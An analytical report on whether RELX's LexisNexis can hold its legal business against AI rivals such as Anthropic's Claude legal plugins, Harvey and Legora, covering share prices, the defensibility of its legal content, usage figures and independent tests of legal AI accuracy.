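RELX's executives argue that AI companies cannot easily take LexisNexis's customers because they do not own its legal content. The argument is fairly strong for legal research but much weaker for the other AI tools that lawyers buy. Harvey and Legora, which mainly sell workflow software, now have combined recurring revenue of more than $600 million a year.

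### The February 2026 share fall

RELX's shares fell about 14 percent on Tuesday 3 February 2026. That afternoon they were down 338 pence at 2,249 pence, according to Stonor's Dow Jones report, *RELX, Wolters Kluwer Shares Plunge on AI Competition Fears*. eWeek's *Anthropic's Legal AI Tool Debut Hits European Data Company Shares* (2026) describes the drop as RELX's steepest one-day fall since 1988.

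A legal plugin for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, set off the fall. Such plugins are packages of instructions and tools that prepare a general assistant for one type of job. Anthropic designed this one for in-house legal teams. It could review contracts, sort incoming non-disclosure agreements, prepare briefings and draft routine replies, and each team could adapt it to its own rules on acceptable risk.

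Some accounts link the fall instead to Claude for Legal, which Anthropic did not launch until May. Global Legal Post's *Anthropic extends legal reach with launch of 12 Claude practice area plugins* distinguishes the two releases and links the fall to the February one. The May launch was much larger, with 12 plugins for areas such as employment law and litigation, and more than 20 connectors, which let Claude work with other companies' software and data.

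The difference matters because the February plugin did not compete with LexisNexis's main product. The investment research firm Morningstar wrote at the time that the plugin "has nothing to do with legal research" (in *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed After Anthropic Debuts Claude Legal*). Claude for Legal came closer to competing with it. The Legal IT Insider article *Claude for Legal* lists research among its new abilities, along with integrations with Westlaw and Practical Law, Thomson Reuters' collection of practical guidance. Artificial Lawyer's *Claude For Legal Launches, May Reshape the Legal Tech World* also lists LexisNexis among the connectors. So by May, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, the two largest owners of American legal content, were connecting their products to a tool that was expected to threaten them.

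Anthropic announced more legal connectors on 28 October in *Introducing artifacts for legal work with Claude* (2026). In *Anthropic goes all in on legal*, the legal technology journalist Ambrogi (2026) judged that the company was very eager to compete in law. Not everyone expects it to displace specialists. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates*, Tommie Tavares-Ferreira of the legal staffing company Lawtrades compared Claude to a Swiss army knife, very useful to a legal team with little money but poor for slicing a steak.

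### What the share price shows about future sales

A share price reflects what investors expect a company's future profits to be worth. Legal is one of RELX's four divisions and earns only about an eighth of the company's profit. If investors valued every pound of profit equally, deciding that Legal was worthless would have lowered RELX's share price by about 12 percent, but the price fell by more than that.

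Shares in Thomson Reuters, which earns 45 percent of its operating profit from legal products by Morningstar's figures, fell 16 percent on the same day. If fear about legal products was the only cause, investors cut the value of its legal business by a little over a third. The same cut to RELX's legal business would have lowered RELX's shares by about 4 percent. Investors must therefore also have been worried about RELX's other divisions, or have been selling information companies as a group. Most of the fall in RELX's shares can't have reflected expectations about LexisNexis's sales.

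The price has since more than recovered. RELX's *Transaction in Own Shares*, a stock exchange notice, gives average prices between 3,058 and 3,095 pence for shares it bought from 30 November to 2 December, almost a fifth above the level before the fall. The price is still well below its early 2025 level because the shares had already been declining for months before Anthropic released the plugin.

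RELX's market value has risen by perhaps 14 percent since the day before the fall, less than its share price, because the company bought back nearly 5 percent of its shares in 2026. According to EconoTimes' *RELX Completes 2026 Buyback After Repurchasing 87.9 Million Shares* (2026), it bought 87.9 million shares for £2.25 billion, an average of about 2,560 pence each. It made most of the purchases in the first half of the year, when the price must often have been below its level at the start of February.

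Both the fall and the recovery are weak evidence of what law firms will buy. The Legal division's growth rose to 10 percent in the months after the fall, which is better evidence but not conclusive, because a firm that decided in February 2026 to replace LexisNexis might have had a contract running until 2028. Koopman similarly writes of the October trading update that demand remains strong but the longer-term threat from AI rivals is untested.

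### RELX's argument

Engstrom, Luff and Walsh have defended LexisNexis's position in answers to analysts and investors. Put together, their answers make an argument with four claims:

1. Legal work needs complete, current and verified law.
2. LexisNexis's collection of that law is very hard to copy.
3. AI that draws on the collection gives better results than AI that does not.
4. Customers will therefore buy their AI from the company that owns the content.

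The last claim does not necessarily follow from the others. A law firm could subscribe to LexisNexis for legal content and use another company's software for most of its AI work.

### Which legal work needs the collection

Walsh gave J.P. Morgan's clients the example of a lawyer looking for a precedent in a securities case. In RELX's transcript of that conversation, Walsh says the text of the decision would probably be useless by itself. The lawyer also needs to know whether the decision still stands, which statutes are related to it, what the legislature intended by them and how experts interpret them. Some disputes depend on a precedent that is fifty or a hundred years old. Since nobody knows which old decision will matter, a collection with gaps is risky even if most searches don't need the missing decisions.

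But a lot of legal work involves little or no research. A company lawyer with 300 non-disclosure agreements to check mainly needs the agreements and the company's own rules on acceptable terms. Walsh said AI had so far succeeded at simple tasks, and most of those need little or no research. In Australia, LexisNexis itself sells small firms a plan that includes AI but not its legal collection.

Walsh replied that AI systems are taking on longer tasks, which are more likely to depend on accurate law at some step. This seems right, since an agent drafting a letter about a Texas non-compete agreement has to find the Texas rule before it can write anything useful. However, it needs the legal database only for that step. If the agent comes from Harvey and can query LexisNexis, the customer gets the accurate law without buying the agent from LexisNexis.

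### How hard the collection is to copy

LexisNexis monitors more than 3,000 courts, and Walsh described what this involves. Some court websites have paywalls or tests to keep out automated visitors. Data feeds break whenever a court redesigns its site, so the company employs teams solely to repair them. Hundreds of runners collect decisions that courts release only on paper. Courts may also revise an opinion three or four times after publishing it, so downloading it once isn't enough.

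The collection also contains material written by LexisNexis or its authors, including treatises (long expert works on one field of law) such as *Collier on Bankruptcy*. Around 2,500 lawyers contribute practical guidance. Engstrom said on the February 2026 call, according to RELX's transcript, that it was "extremely hard, if not impossible" for anyone else to build a combination worth as much to customers.

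American court opinions may offer LexisNexis little protection from rivals, because nobody can own the copyright in them and free collections exist. Harvard Law School's library scanned about 6.7 million published decisions and since 2024 has let anyone, including LexisNexis's commercial rivals, reuse them. Ravel Law, a start-up that LexisNexis bought in 2017, helped pay for the scanning. CourtListener, a free website run by the non-profit Free Law Project, gathers new opinions as courts release them.

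The US Supreme Court weakened publishers' position slightly in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020). It held that Georgia had no copyright in the notes that LexisNexis had written for the state's official code. But the decision depended on the legislature being the legal author of those notes, so it doesn't cover notes that LexisNexis writes for its own products.

The parts of the collection differ a great deal in how well they resist copying.

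| Part of the collection | Who can reuse the text | What a rival would still find difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Published court opinions | Anyone | Keeping up with thousands of courts |
| Unpublished orders and old legislative records | Usually anyone who can find them | Walsh says some survive only in LexisNexis's archive |
| Headnotes and case summaries | LexisNexis | Writing new ones and checking them |
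| Shepard's | LexisNexis | Collecting nearly every later case before judging whether an earlier one still stands |
| Treatises | LexisNexis and its licensees | Recruiting experts whom judges and lawyers already trust |
| Licensed news and restricted public records | Companies with the necessary contracts and legal permission | Negotiating with thousands of sources and complying with privacy law |

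Free collections compete seriously with the content in the first row of the table, but less with the content further down. Harvard's collection is about a twentieth the size of the 144 million US case-law documents that RELX counts. That gap makes Harvard's collection look weaker than it is, because RELX's total presumably includes many minor orders, while Harvard scanned the published volumes that contain most binding precedent. Harvard's collection may well include the leading case on a common contract law question, but it is much less likely to include a county court order from last week.

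AI has made annotation much cheaper than it was with human editors. Suppose a rival uses a model to summarize each of Harvard's 6.7 million decisions. If a decision averages 5,000 tokens and a summary 500, and the model costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, the bill is about $50,000. Doing the same for 144 million documents would cost about $1.1 million. These prices and lengths are assumptions, but even a bill ten times larger would be small for a company like Harvey.

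Checking the summaries would be the expensive part. If 1 percent of the 6.7 million were wrong, 67,000 summaries would misstate the law. Errors in a citator are even more serious, because a single missed overruling can ruin an argument. A rival would need lawyers to check the model's work, and several years of reliable results before cautious firms trusted it.

Kerven asked Walsh whether AI makes it easier for competitors to copy some of the content. Walsh replied that the value lies in how the parts fit together and in the depth of the historical record. That is a fair answer for the collection as a whole, but AI could still make several of the parts much cheaper to reproduce. The advantage will probably shrink sooner for ordinary research questions than for obscure ones.

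### Copying a publisher's notes

Copyright law gives LexisNexis some protection against the quicker route of training an AI system on a publisher's existing notes. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled for Thomson Reuters in its case against ROSS Intelligence. ROSS, a start-up, had used Westlaw's case summaries to train a competing legal search tool. The court rejected ROSS's defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent, as The Rio Times reported in November in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

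The ruling concerns Westlaw, but its reasoning should also help LexisNexis, whose headnotes serve the same purpose. It also supports Walsh's statement that "others cannot train on our content", which is based on the company's customer contracts as well as copyright.

The ruling's reach is limited, though. The court distinguished ROSS's search tool from generative AI, so it remains open whether a developer may train a language model on such notes. The ruling also binds only the federal courts in the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. And a rival that has a model write new summaries of public court opinions isn't copying anyone's notes. A company starting today needs Westlaw's summaries much less than ROSS did, because the technology of ROSS's time learned from large numbers of human-written examples.

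### Buying a collection

A rival can also buy a legal database instead of building one. In 2025 Clio, a Canadian company that sells software for running law firms, bought the international legal database vLex for $1 billion. vLex had merged with the American database Fastcase two years earlier, so the purchase included a collection of American law. Clio did not get LexisNexis's treatises or Shepard's, but it can now offer small firms an AI assistant with its own legal content, the combination that RELX says sets its products apart.

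The larger AI companies can afford the price. *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026) puts the total Harvey has raised since 2022 at more than $1.5 billion. A shortage of large databases for sale may be a greater obstacle than money.

In April 2026, RELX proposed to acquire Doctrine, a French company that sells legal research with workflow tools and AI. On the July call, Thymen Rundberg of ING asked what Doctrine would bring that LexisNexis could not easily build. According to RELX's transcript, Luff replied that Doctrine had spent about a decade building "a very valuable content set in France" and some very good workflow tools. Luff also said the deal was small for the group.

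Doctrine only partly supports RELX's argument. The deal fits the claim that content is valuable and that AI works best on top of it. But LexisNexis already had a French legal business, with titles far older than Doctrine, and a newcomer still built a collection good enough for RELX to want it. This may have been easier in France, which is a smaller legal market than the United States and has one national system instead of fifty states, but it shows that a newcomer can build such a collection in ten years.

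In the United States, Thomson Reuters also has a comparable collection in Westlaw, which has its own headnotes, citator and AI assistant. Luff said in February that legal research is "very consolidated" between two big players, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Owning content therefore protects both companies from newcomers but does little to protect LexisNexis from Westlaw.

### Whether the content makes the AI better

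Searching a legal database before answering should give LexisNexis's AI an advantage over a model that relies only on its training data. Walsh said that LexisNexis earned the highest marks in the market for answer quality in its regular tests with customers. A company's own tests are weak evidence, and the independent accuracy tests in the next section are a better guide.

The size of the advantage depends on the alternative. LexisNexis would look impressive beside a chatbot with no legal sources, but its real competitors include Westlaw's assistant, tools built on vLex or on free case law, and Claude with a connector to one of these. Against them, LexisNexis has to show that its extra documents and notes change the answer, which they will only for some questions. Several competitors should correctly answer a question settled by a statute and one famous case, but perhaps only one will if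 the answer depends on an unpublished order from 1974.

LexisNexis can't claim much advantage from the AI models it uses, because they come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as its rivals' models do. Legora's chief executive, Junestrand (2026), makes a similar point in *We just raised another $550 million to bring AI to the legal industry*, writing that once every serious company builds on the same models, they "stop being the difference". Engstrom would agree, but the two executives disagree about what replaces the model as the main advantage. Engstrom thinks it is the legal collection, while Junestrand thinks it is how well a system can draw on a firm's own work and whether a partner will trust it with a deal.

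Both can be right, depending on the task. A litigator who needs authority for an argument gains more from LexisNexis's legal collection. A lawyer drafting a share purchase agreement may gain more from the many similar agreements the firm has already drafted, which LexisNexis, like Legora, can reach only by connecting to the firm's document archive.

### Harvey and Legora

Harvey's and Legora's sales are the best available test of whether lawyers will buy AI from the content owner. On the July call, Packer said the two companies had more than $400 million of annual recurring revenue combined. Their executives have since given higher figures. Harvey's co-founder Winston Weinberg put its recurring revenue at over $400 million in September, as Ambrogi reports, and Junestrand put Legora's at over $200 million in October.

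| | Harvey | Legora | LexisNexis's Legal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | Over $400m recurring | Over $200m recurring | About $2.4bn in 2025 |
| Customers | More than 3,000 | More than 2,400 | Many tens of thousands of institutions |
| Valuation | $15.5bn | $8.8bn | RELX trades only as a whole |

Harvey and Legora's combined recurring revenue is about a quarter of the Legal division's 2025 revenue, but it is growing much faster. Growing at 10 percent, the division adds about $240 million a year. The two companies added around $200 million between the figures Packer cited in July and the ones their founders gave in the autumn. Packer's figure may have been several months old, so the true pace is uncertain. Recurring revenue is also a projection from current contracts, and it is less certain for Legora, which charges partly by usage. Still, these figures would have to be very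 wrong for the two companies not to be growing much faster than the division.

Weinberg also says that Harvey's customers include 80 percent of the top 100 law firms. Almost all firms of that size need a major legal database, so many of them must be paying Harvey as well as LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or both. These firms are evidently willing to buy AI from a company that doesn't own the content.

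In February, Steve Liechti of Deutsche Numis asked RELX why a lawyer at a large or small firm who already works in Harvey or Legora would also buy Protégé as a workflow tool. Luff said that LexisNexis has a significant advantage in research and in any other task that relies on the latest law, and pointed to its hundreds of thousands of Lexis+ AI users. Luff's answer explains why the lawyer would keep a research subscription, but not why they would pay extra for Protégé's contract review or document analysis. It also did not distinguish between large and small firms.

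Engstrom added that RELX sees such companies "more as complements than competitors". The results so far are consistent with that, since the Legal division's growth has risen while Harvey and Legora expanded. They have not visibly taken revenue from LexisNexis, but they may have taken growth it could have had. If a firm has $500,000 for new AI tools and spends $400,000 of it on Harvey, LexisNexis can report a larger contract with that firm and still have lost most of the new spending.

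The 90 percent figure cannot show a loss of this kind, because it counts only what customers bought from LexisNexis. If ten firms each spend $90,000 on new AI from LexisNexis, and other customers buy $100,000 of its older products, AI makes up 90 percent of its new sales. If seven of those firms choose Harvey instead, LexisNexis's AI sales fall from $900,000 to $270,000, but AI still makes up 90 percent if its sales of older products also fall, to $30,000.

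Investors appear to expect a lot from the newer companies. Legal earns about an eighth of RELX's profit, and an eighth of RELX's market value would be roughly $9 billion, compared with $15.5 billion for Harvey. The comparison is crude. Legal might be worth more than an eighth because it grows faster than the rest of RELX, and Harvey's price was set by a few investors in a private funding round, where investors often get protections that ordinary shareholders don't have. Legal earned £415 million of profit in 2025, while Harvey's figures cover only revenue.

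Workflow companies are vulnerable in a way that LexisNexis is not, because Anthropic now offers many of the same workflows itself. Ambrogi asks what this will mean for the companies that sell them. If contract review becomes a standard feature of Claude, a company that mainly sells contract review is in trouble, while a company that also owns Shepard's still has something to sell. Engstrom said in February that Harvey and Legora had publicly named the language-model companies' own tools as their biggest threat. Harvey's response includes training its own model, Tenet. Legora has more than 150 former lawyers who help customers use its software, and Junestrand says its daily users spend over two hours a day in it.

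### Selling answers through other companies' software

LexisNexis also lets other companies offer its AI inside their products. Under its agreement with Harvey, lawyers can ask Lexis+ AI a legal question and get the answer within Harvey, but Harvey does not receive a copy of the collection. LexisNexis's agreement with Luminance, a British company whose software reviews contracts, also covers answers but not the content itself. Walsh said in 2025 that LexisNexis had about 25 partnerships in which its tools work inside or alongside other software, none of them material to its results.

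This is a sensible way to guard the collection. If LexisNexis handed over its documents, Harvey could process them, add its own notes and eventually need LexisNexis less. When Donnelly asked in February whether RELX would license its data for tools such as Claude Cowork, Engstrom said no, except perhaps for "small slivers" in less important areas. The connector that Anthropic announced in May doesn't necessarily contradict that refusal, since a connector can give a subscriber an answer or a few passages without handing over the database. In June, LexisNexis (2026) described a similar arrangement with Microsoft that brings Protégé's answers into Microsoft 365 Copilot.

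A drawback of the arrangement for LexisNexis is that a lawyer who spends the day in Harvey and occasionally receives an answer from LexisNexis may come to think of Harvey as the main product. In the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Harvey's strategic evolution*, Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins interpret Harvey's strategy as an attempt to become the platform on which others build, rather than just a legal chatbot. If Harvey succeeds, it would have more influence over which database its users see first, and could press LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters to compete on price.

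Walsh expected the opposite: Harvey's users would discover Lexis+ AI and then buy more from LexisNexis. Either could happen, and the agreement's terms would help show which is more likely. Kerven asked how the companies share the revenue, but Walsh did not say. RELX's venture arm also owns a stake in Harvey, so RELX would gain something if Harvey did well. Walsh did not give the size of the stake, and a small one would do little to make up for lost customers.

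### A $5 billion market and a $25 billion market

In his July answer to Packer, Engstrom largely gave up the broadest version of the claim about customers. He separated the $5 billion market for legal information from the $25 billion market for legal software. He said many people expect the software market to reach $75 billion to $100 billion in ten years, and that RELX is "not going to be the leader" in it. RELX will instead sell tools for work that uses its content.

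Walsh had sounded more ambitious ten months earlier, telling J.P. Morgan's clients that LexisNexis had moved from the information market into the US legal services market, worth more than $400 billion. Both descriptions can be true, because a company can sell into a large market without leading it. But an investor who heard only Walsh would have expected LexisNexis to compete for much of the business that Engstrom now leaves to Harvey, Legora and others.

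The narrower aim is easier to defend with content but leaves less room to grow. North America provides 68 percent of the Legal division's revenue, or about $1.6 billion in 2025. Nearly all of that probably comes from the United States, and if most of it is for legal information, LexisNexis already has close to a third of Engstrom's $5 billion market. If its North American revenue grew 10 percent a year, it would pass $4 billion in ten years. To reach that figure, LexisNexis would have to take a lot of business from Thomson Reuters, persuade lawyers to spend far more on legal information, or sell more of the workflow tools it says it does not plan to compete over.

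The two markets are also becoming harder to separate. Protégé reviews contracts and analyses a firm's own documents, as Harvey and Legora do. Clio has moved the other way, from software into legal information. Engstrom's distinction describes where most of LexisNexis's revenue comes from today, but it doesn't matter to customers who want one AI assistant for both kinds of work.

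## Whether lawyers use the tools and how accurate they are

RELX's executives say that hundreds of thousands of people use Lexis+ AI, but they don't say what share of the lawyers with access to it use it regularly. The independent evidence on its accuracy dates from the spring of 2024, when Magesh, Surani and colleagues found false or wrongly sourced statements in about 17 percent of its answers (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024). LexisNexis has changed the product a great deal since then. An independent test from October 2025 did not include any LexisNexis tool.

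### Buying, access, use and benefit

Suppose a firm of 200 lawyers buys Lexis+ with Protégé and gives 150 of them access. In a typical month, 60 use the assistant, and 30 do faster or better work because of it. The 90 percent figure covers only the purchase. RELX has also reported on access and use, but only in growth rates and very round totals.

| Date and speaker | Access | Use |
|---|---|---|
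| September 2025, Walsh | Entitled users up 91% in a year | Active users up 92% in a year; "hundreds of thousands" of workflow activities a month |
| February 2026, Luff | Customers with enterprise-wide subscriptions more than doubled in a year | Usage rising faster than the number of those customers |
| July 2026, Engstrom | Number of institutions growing | Number of users growing faster than institutions, and usage faster than users |

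Walsh's nearly equal growth rates mean that the share of entitled people who were active stayed about the same, but they don't show whether that share was 50 percent or 5 percent. Walsh also didn't define "active", which could mean using the assistant every day or once a year.

RELX's transcript of the J.P. Morgan conversation gives the monthly total of workflow activities as "hundreds of thousands," the same description used for the number of users. The phrase could mean anything from 200,000 to 900,000, so the average user ran roughly between one workflow every four or five months and four or five a month. Even the top of that range is modest for software that is supposed to support a lawyer's daily work. However, Walsh was probably counting only Protégé's preset tasks, not ordinary research questions, and he said the total had grown by about 75 percent in several months.

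It is also unclear who the users are. LexisNexis gave all American law students and faculty access to Lexis+ AI in February 2024. American law schools have more than 100,000 students, so students could make up a large part of a user total in the hundreds of thousands. RELX's executives have not said whether the total includes students.

There is also no reliable total to compare the number of AI users with. Walsh said LexisNexis had 4.5 million users worldwide, which would mean that between 4 and 20 percent of them use Lexis+ AI. But in July 2026 Engstrom spoke of "many hundreds of thousands of users" of the company's products, so he and Walsh must have been counting different groups.

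Engstrom's July statement is better evidence of real use. If usage grows faster than the number of users, the average user is doing more with the product, which would be odd if firms were buying it and not using it. But a few heavy users could account for the growth. If 10 lawyers at a firm go from 50 requests a month to 100 while the other 90 stay at one, the firm's total rises from 590 to 1,090, even though most of its lawyers use the product no more than before.

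RELX evidently keeps more precise usage figures. On the same call, according to RELX's transcript, Engstrom said that active users of LeapSpace, the assistant for scientists, had almost doubled in the 90 days to June. When Packer asked for comparable figures on the legal tools, Engstrom said only that customers had "very high usage". Rivals are selective too. Junestrand's figure of more than two hours a day covers only Legora's daily users, so it leaves out licence holders who rarely open the software.

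### What surveys of lawyers count

Thomson Reuters surveys professional firms about AI every year. In its 2026 report, it found that 40 percent of organisations were using generative AI, up from 22 percent in 2025, according to Colliander's Realtid article on LexisNexis's sales. The figure was 41 percent for law firms and 47 percent for corporate legal departments. Colliander gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the question. Thomson Reuters sells AI to lawyers, so it benefits if people think everyone is adopting it, but that gives it little reason to exaggerate the year-to-year change.

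According to this survey, most law firms were not yet using generative AI, and the share of lawyers using it could be much lower than the share of firms. For example, if ten firms have 100 lawyers each and the only users are ten lawyers at each of four firms, then 40 percent of the firms use it but only 4 percent of the lawyers do.

Figures on AI use from early 2024, collected by Magesh and colleagues, vary widely with the question asked. At least 41 of the 100 largest American firms had begun to use some form of AI. In a broader sample of 384 firms, 35 percent worked with at least one supplier of generative AI. But in a survey of 1,200 lawyers in the United Kingdom, only 14 percent said they used generative AI tools at least weekly. The samples and countries differ, so the 35 and 14 percent figures are not exactly comparable, but a gap in that direction is to be expected. All of these shares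 are surely higher now.

None of the surveys is specific to LexisNexis. The Thomson Reuters figures count a firm as a user of generative AI even if its lawyers use only ChatGPT or Harvey, and they should not count a firm that pays for Protégé but doesn't use it.

In LexisNexis's own survey of nearly 900 British lawyers, which Colliander also cites, almost seven in ten respondents saw weaknesses in junior colleagues' ability to verify information and check sources, and 72 percent said juniors' biggest skill gap was deep legal reasoning. LexisNexis tells customers that a lawyer must review what its AI produces, but if the respondents are right, many of the people who would do that review are not good at it.

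### The Stanford test of 2024

Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale wrote 202 questions and registered them publicly before the main test. Registering questions in advance stops researchers from running many and reporting only the ones that make a product look bad. The set had 80 general questions of law, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 about a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption that a good answer should correct.

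The researchers pasted each question into Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, and read the answers themselves. They first judged whether each answer was correct, meaning that it was relevant and contained nothing false. They then classed a correct answer as grounded if it cited suitable legal sources for its main points, and misgrounded if it cited sources that did not support them. They counted incorrect or misgrounded answers as hallucinations, and refusals or correct answers without citations as incomplete.

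| Tool | Accurate and grounded | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | About 17% |

Lexis+ AI did best by a wide margin. All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a legal database, which supports LexisNexis's claim that searching real documents helps. But about one in five complete answers from Lexis+ AI (17 of every 82) still contained a hallucination.

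The 17 percent is based on 202 questions, so the true rate for questions of this kind could be anywhere from about 12 to 22 percent because of chance alone. The grading also required judgement. A fourth grader who scored 48 of the answers without seeing the first scores agreed with those scores 85 percent of the time.

Lexis+ AI's lower hallucination rate seems to be partly due to its shorter answers. They averaged 219 words, compared with 350 for Westlaw, and a single false statement was enough for a whole answer to count as a hallucination. Per hundred words, Westlaw's rate was only about a fifth higher, though this is a crude adjustment.

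The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, such as those involving overruled cases and disagreements between courts, so the 17 percent rate of false answers does not show how often lawyers get them in practice. A lawyer who asks for the filing deadline in a familiar court has an easier question. However, the tools were most accurate on questions with false assumptions, so these trick questions did not lower the scores. In one, Lexis+ AI corrected a mistaken premise about a time limit under the False Claims Act and cited the updated statute.

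### How a real citation can mislead

Checking that the cited case exists would not catch many of the errors. In one answer, Lexis+ AI described a rule from the California case *Arturo D.* that allowed police to search a car when the driver could not produce documents. It cited *People v. Lopez*, a real case that had overruled *Arturo D.* In another answer, it described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited the decision that had struck the law down.

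A citator can miss the problem too. In a trial run excluded from their results, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, which the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It answered as if the test still applied and cited a case that described the old rule. No court had overruled that case, so the citation appeared with a favourable Shepard's symbol. The symbol was correct for the cited case but did not cover the older case discussed in it, which a lawyer would need to know about.

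A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described the same kind of error, saying that the Westlaw and LexisNexis assistants often cite cases that don't stand for the stated principle. In one example, the answer to a question about temporary insanity in Missouri sounded reasonable, but the cited case did not say what the assistant claimed. The defender didn't say which product gave that answer. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that the problem had not disappeared by 2025.

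*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests of legal AI should check whether the cited authority supports each important claim for the place, date and type of proceeding in question. A case may support a statement in Ohio but not in Texas, or may have supported it in 2015 but not now. This standard is sensible, but it makes testing slow and expensive because someone who knows the law has to read the sources.

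### LexisNexis's reply and Walsh's claim

LexisNexis disputed the Stanford results and also advertised them. Jeff Pfeifer, then its chief product officer for North America and the United Kingdom, gave no number but said the company's own data suggested "a much lower rate of hallucination", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). Thomson Reuters, also citing its own testing, put the accuracy of its Westlaw tool at about 90 percent, compared with the 42 percent that the Stanford researchers found, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024).

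Pfeifer's better argument was that the study predated an update. Magesh and colleagues finished testing Lexis+ AI on 22 April 2024, and later that month LexisNexis released a second version of its retrieval system, which Pfeifer said addressed many of the problems the study had found. The researchers acknowledged that their results did not cover the new version, and that Lexis+ AI's answers had changed even during testing.

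LexisNexis's post *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* promoted the finding that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI. The ratio is correct, but the comparison favored LexisNexis because Ask Practical Law AI searches only Thomson Reuters' practical guidance, and Thomson Reuters said it was never meant for research into cases and statutes. Lexis+ AI was accurate about one and a half times as often as Westlaw's research tool. Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to that tool three times before they could test it.

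In the same post, LexisNexis described its promise to customers as "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free", and said no generative AI tool could deliver complete accuracy. The promise means only that each link leads to a real document, so the *Arturo D.* answer would satisfy it. Pfeifer said the company could not validate citations without links, and that the product told users so. Magesh and colleagues mention a report that Lexis+ AI cited cases from 2025 during 2024, which would be invented cases even under LexisNexis's narrow definition.

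Walsh said in September 2025 that hallucination was "basically not an issue for us", a stronger claim than LexisNexis made in its own post for customers. This may have been nearly true if he meant invented cases, given the checks LexisNexis had added. But if he meant false or unsupported statements in general, the claim needed evidence, and he gave none. He also said the company basically hadn't "had an issue with this", but a lack of complaints would not rule out errors that users failed to notice.

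Even a low error rate would matter at LexisNexis's size. If its tools gave 500,000 answers a month and 1 percent were wrong in an important way, lawyers would receive 5,000 bad answers a month. Language models have improved greatly since early 2024, and LexisNexis has added an agentic assistant and a separate citation checker, so the error rate for Lexis+ with Protégé is probably well below 17 percent, but LexisNexis has not published one.

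### Newer tests without LexisNexis

The most useful recent comparison comes from Vals AI, a company that tests AI products. Vals AI initially evaluated Lexis+ AI for its first legal report, which covered tasks such as summarising documents and extracting data, but LexisNexis withdrew, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). Harvey, Thomson Reuters and vLex were among those that stayed in. The second report covered legal research. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters opted in, and their spokespeople did not say why, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), while vLex agreed to take part and then withdrew.

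Vals AI lets companies withdraw before it publishes, so a company that expects a poor score can keep it from being published. The published scores therefore probably make the industry's tools look better than they are. LexisNexis may have withdrawn Lexis+ AI because it did badly, or because the company objected to the questions or the format. But Walsh was telling investors in the same year that LexisNexis had the highest answer quality in the market, and a public test would have been a good place to show it.

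Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared three smaller legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT and with practising lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI. Law firms supplied 200 questions with model answers. Vals AI collected the responses in July 2025 and anonymised them before lawyers and law librarians scored them. Accuracy counted for 50 percent of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40 percent, and clarity for 10 percent.

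All four AI products outscored the lawyers overall, with scores of 74 to 78 percent against the lawyers' 69 percent. On accuracy alone, the legal products averaged 80 percent, ChatGPT also scored 80, and the lawyers scored 71. Lawyers make research mistakes too, which gives some context for the Stanford figures. But the lawyers lost some points because they wrote short answers, which could omit parts of the model answer.

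The scores can't be compared with the 65 percent from Stanford to measure progress. Vals AI's graders could give partial credit, while Magesh and colleagues rejected any answer that contained a false statement. The questions were also different, and Vals AI usually told the tools which jurisdiction to search, which removes a common source of error.

The legal products led ChatGPT by 6 points on the quality of their sources, but not on accuracy. This modestly supports RELX's argument that a legal database makes AI better. The three companies had much smaller collections than LexisNexis, so Lexis+ AI might have had a larger lead. Participants scored an average of 14 points lower on questions that covered more than one jurisdiction, though there were only 14 such questions. All the participants struggled with the single question that asked for a survey of fifty states, a task for which LexisNexis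 sells a special feature. Vals AI thought such a feature would do much better than the plain prompts it used.

Vals AI disclosed that at least one participant was also its customer. Its test covered single questions with no follow-up, which is not how most lawyers do research.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) reviews the small peer-reviewed literature on legal AI and lists only one test of errors in commercial research tools, evidently the Stanford one. In another study in the review, law professors compared AI answers about contract law with answers from other professors and generally preferred the AI's. Their preference does not establish that the AI's answers were reliable, especially when the usual errors are hard to spot. According to the review, such studies also appear slowly while the products change quickly.

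As a result, old numbers are still cited. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (August 2026) still gives the Stanford figure of about one error in six queries as the measure of how retrieval-based legal tools perform. Magesh and colleagues published a journal version of their study in April 2025, which makes the figure look a year newer than the answers it is based on. The figure should not be taken as the error rate of the product that LexisNexis sells today, but its age does not prove that the problem is gone.

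### Whether the tools improve legal work

An inaccurate tool can still be useful if checking its work takes less time than doing the work from scratch. LawNext reports that the lawyers in the Vals AI test took about 23 minutes per question, while the AI products took seconds or minutes. If a lawyer then needs 15 minutes to read the cited cases, the tool saves about 8 minutes. Skipping that reading would save more time but increase the risk of missing an error.

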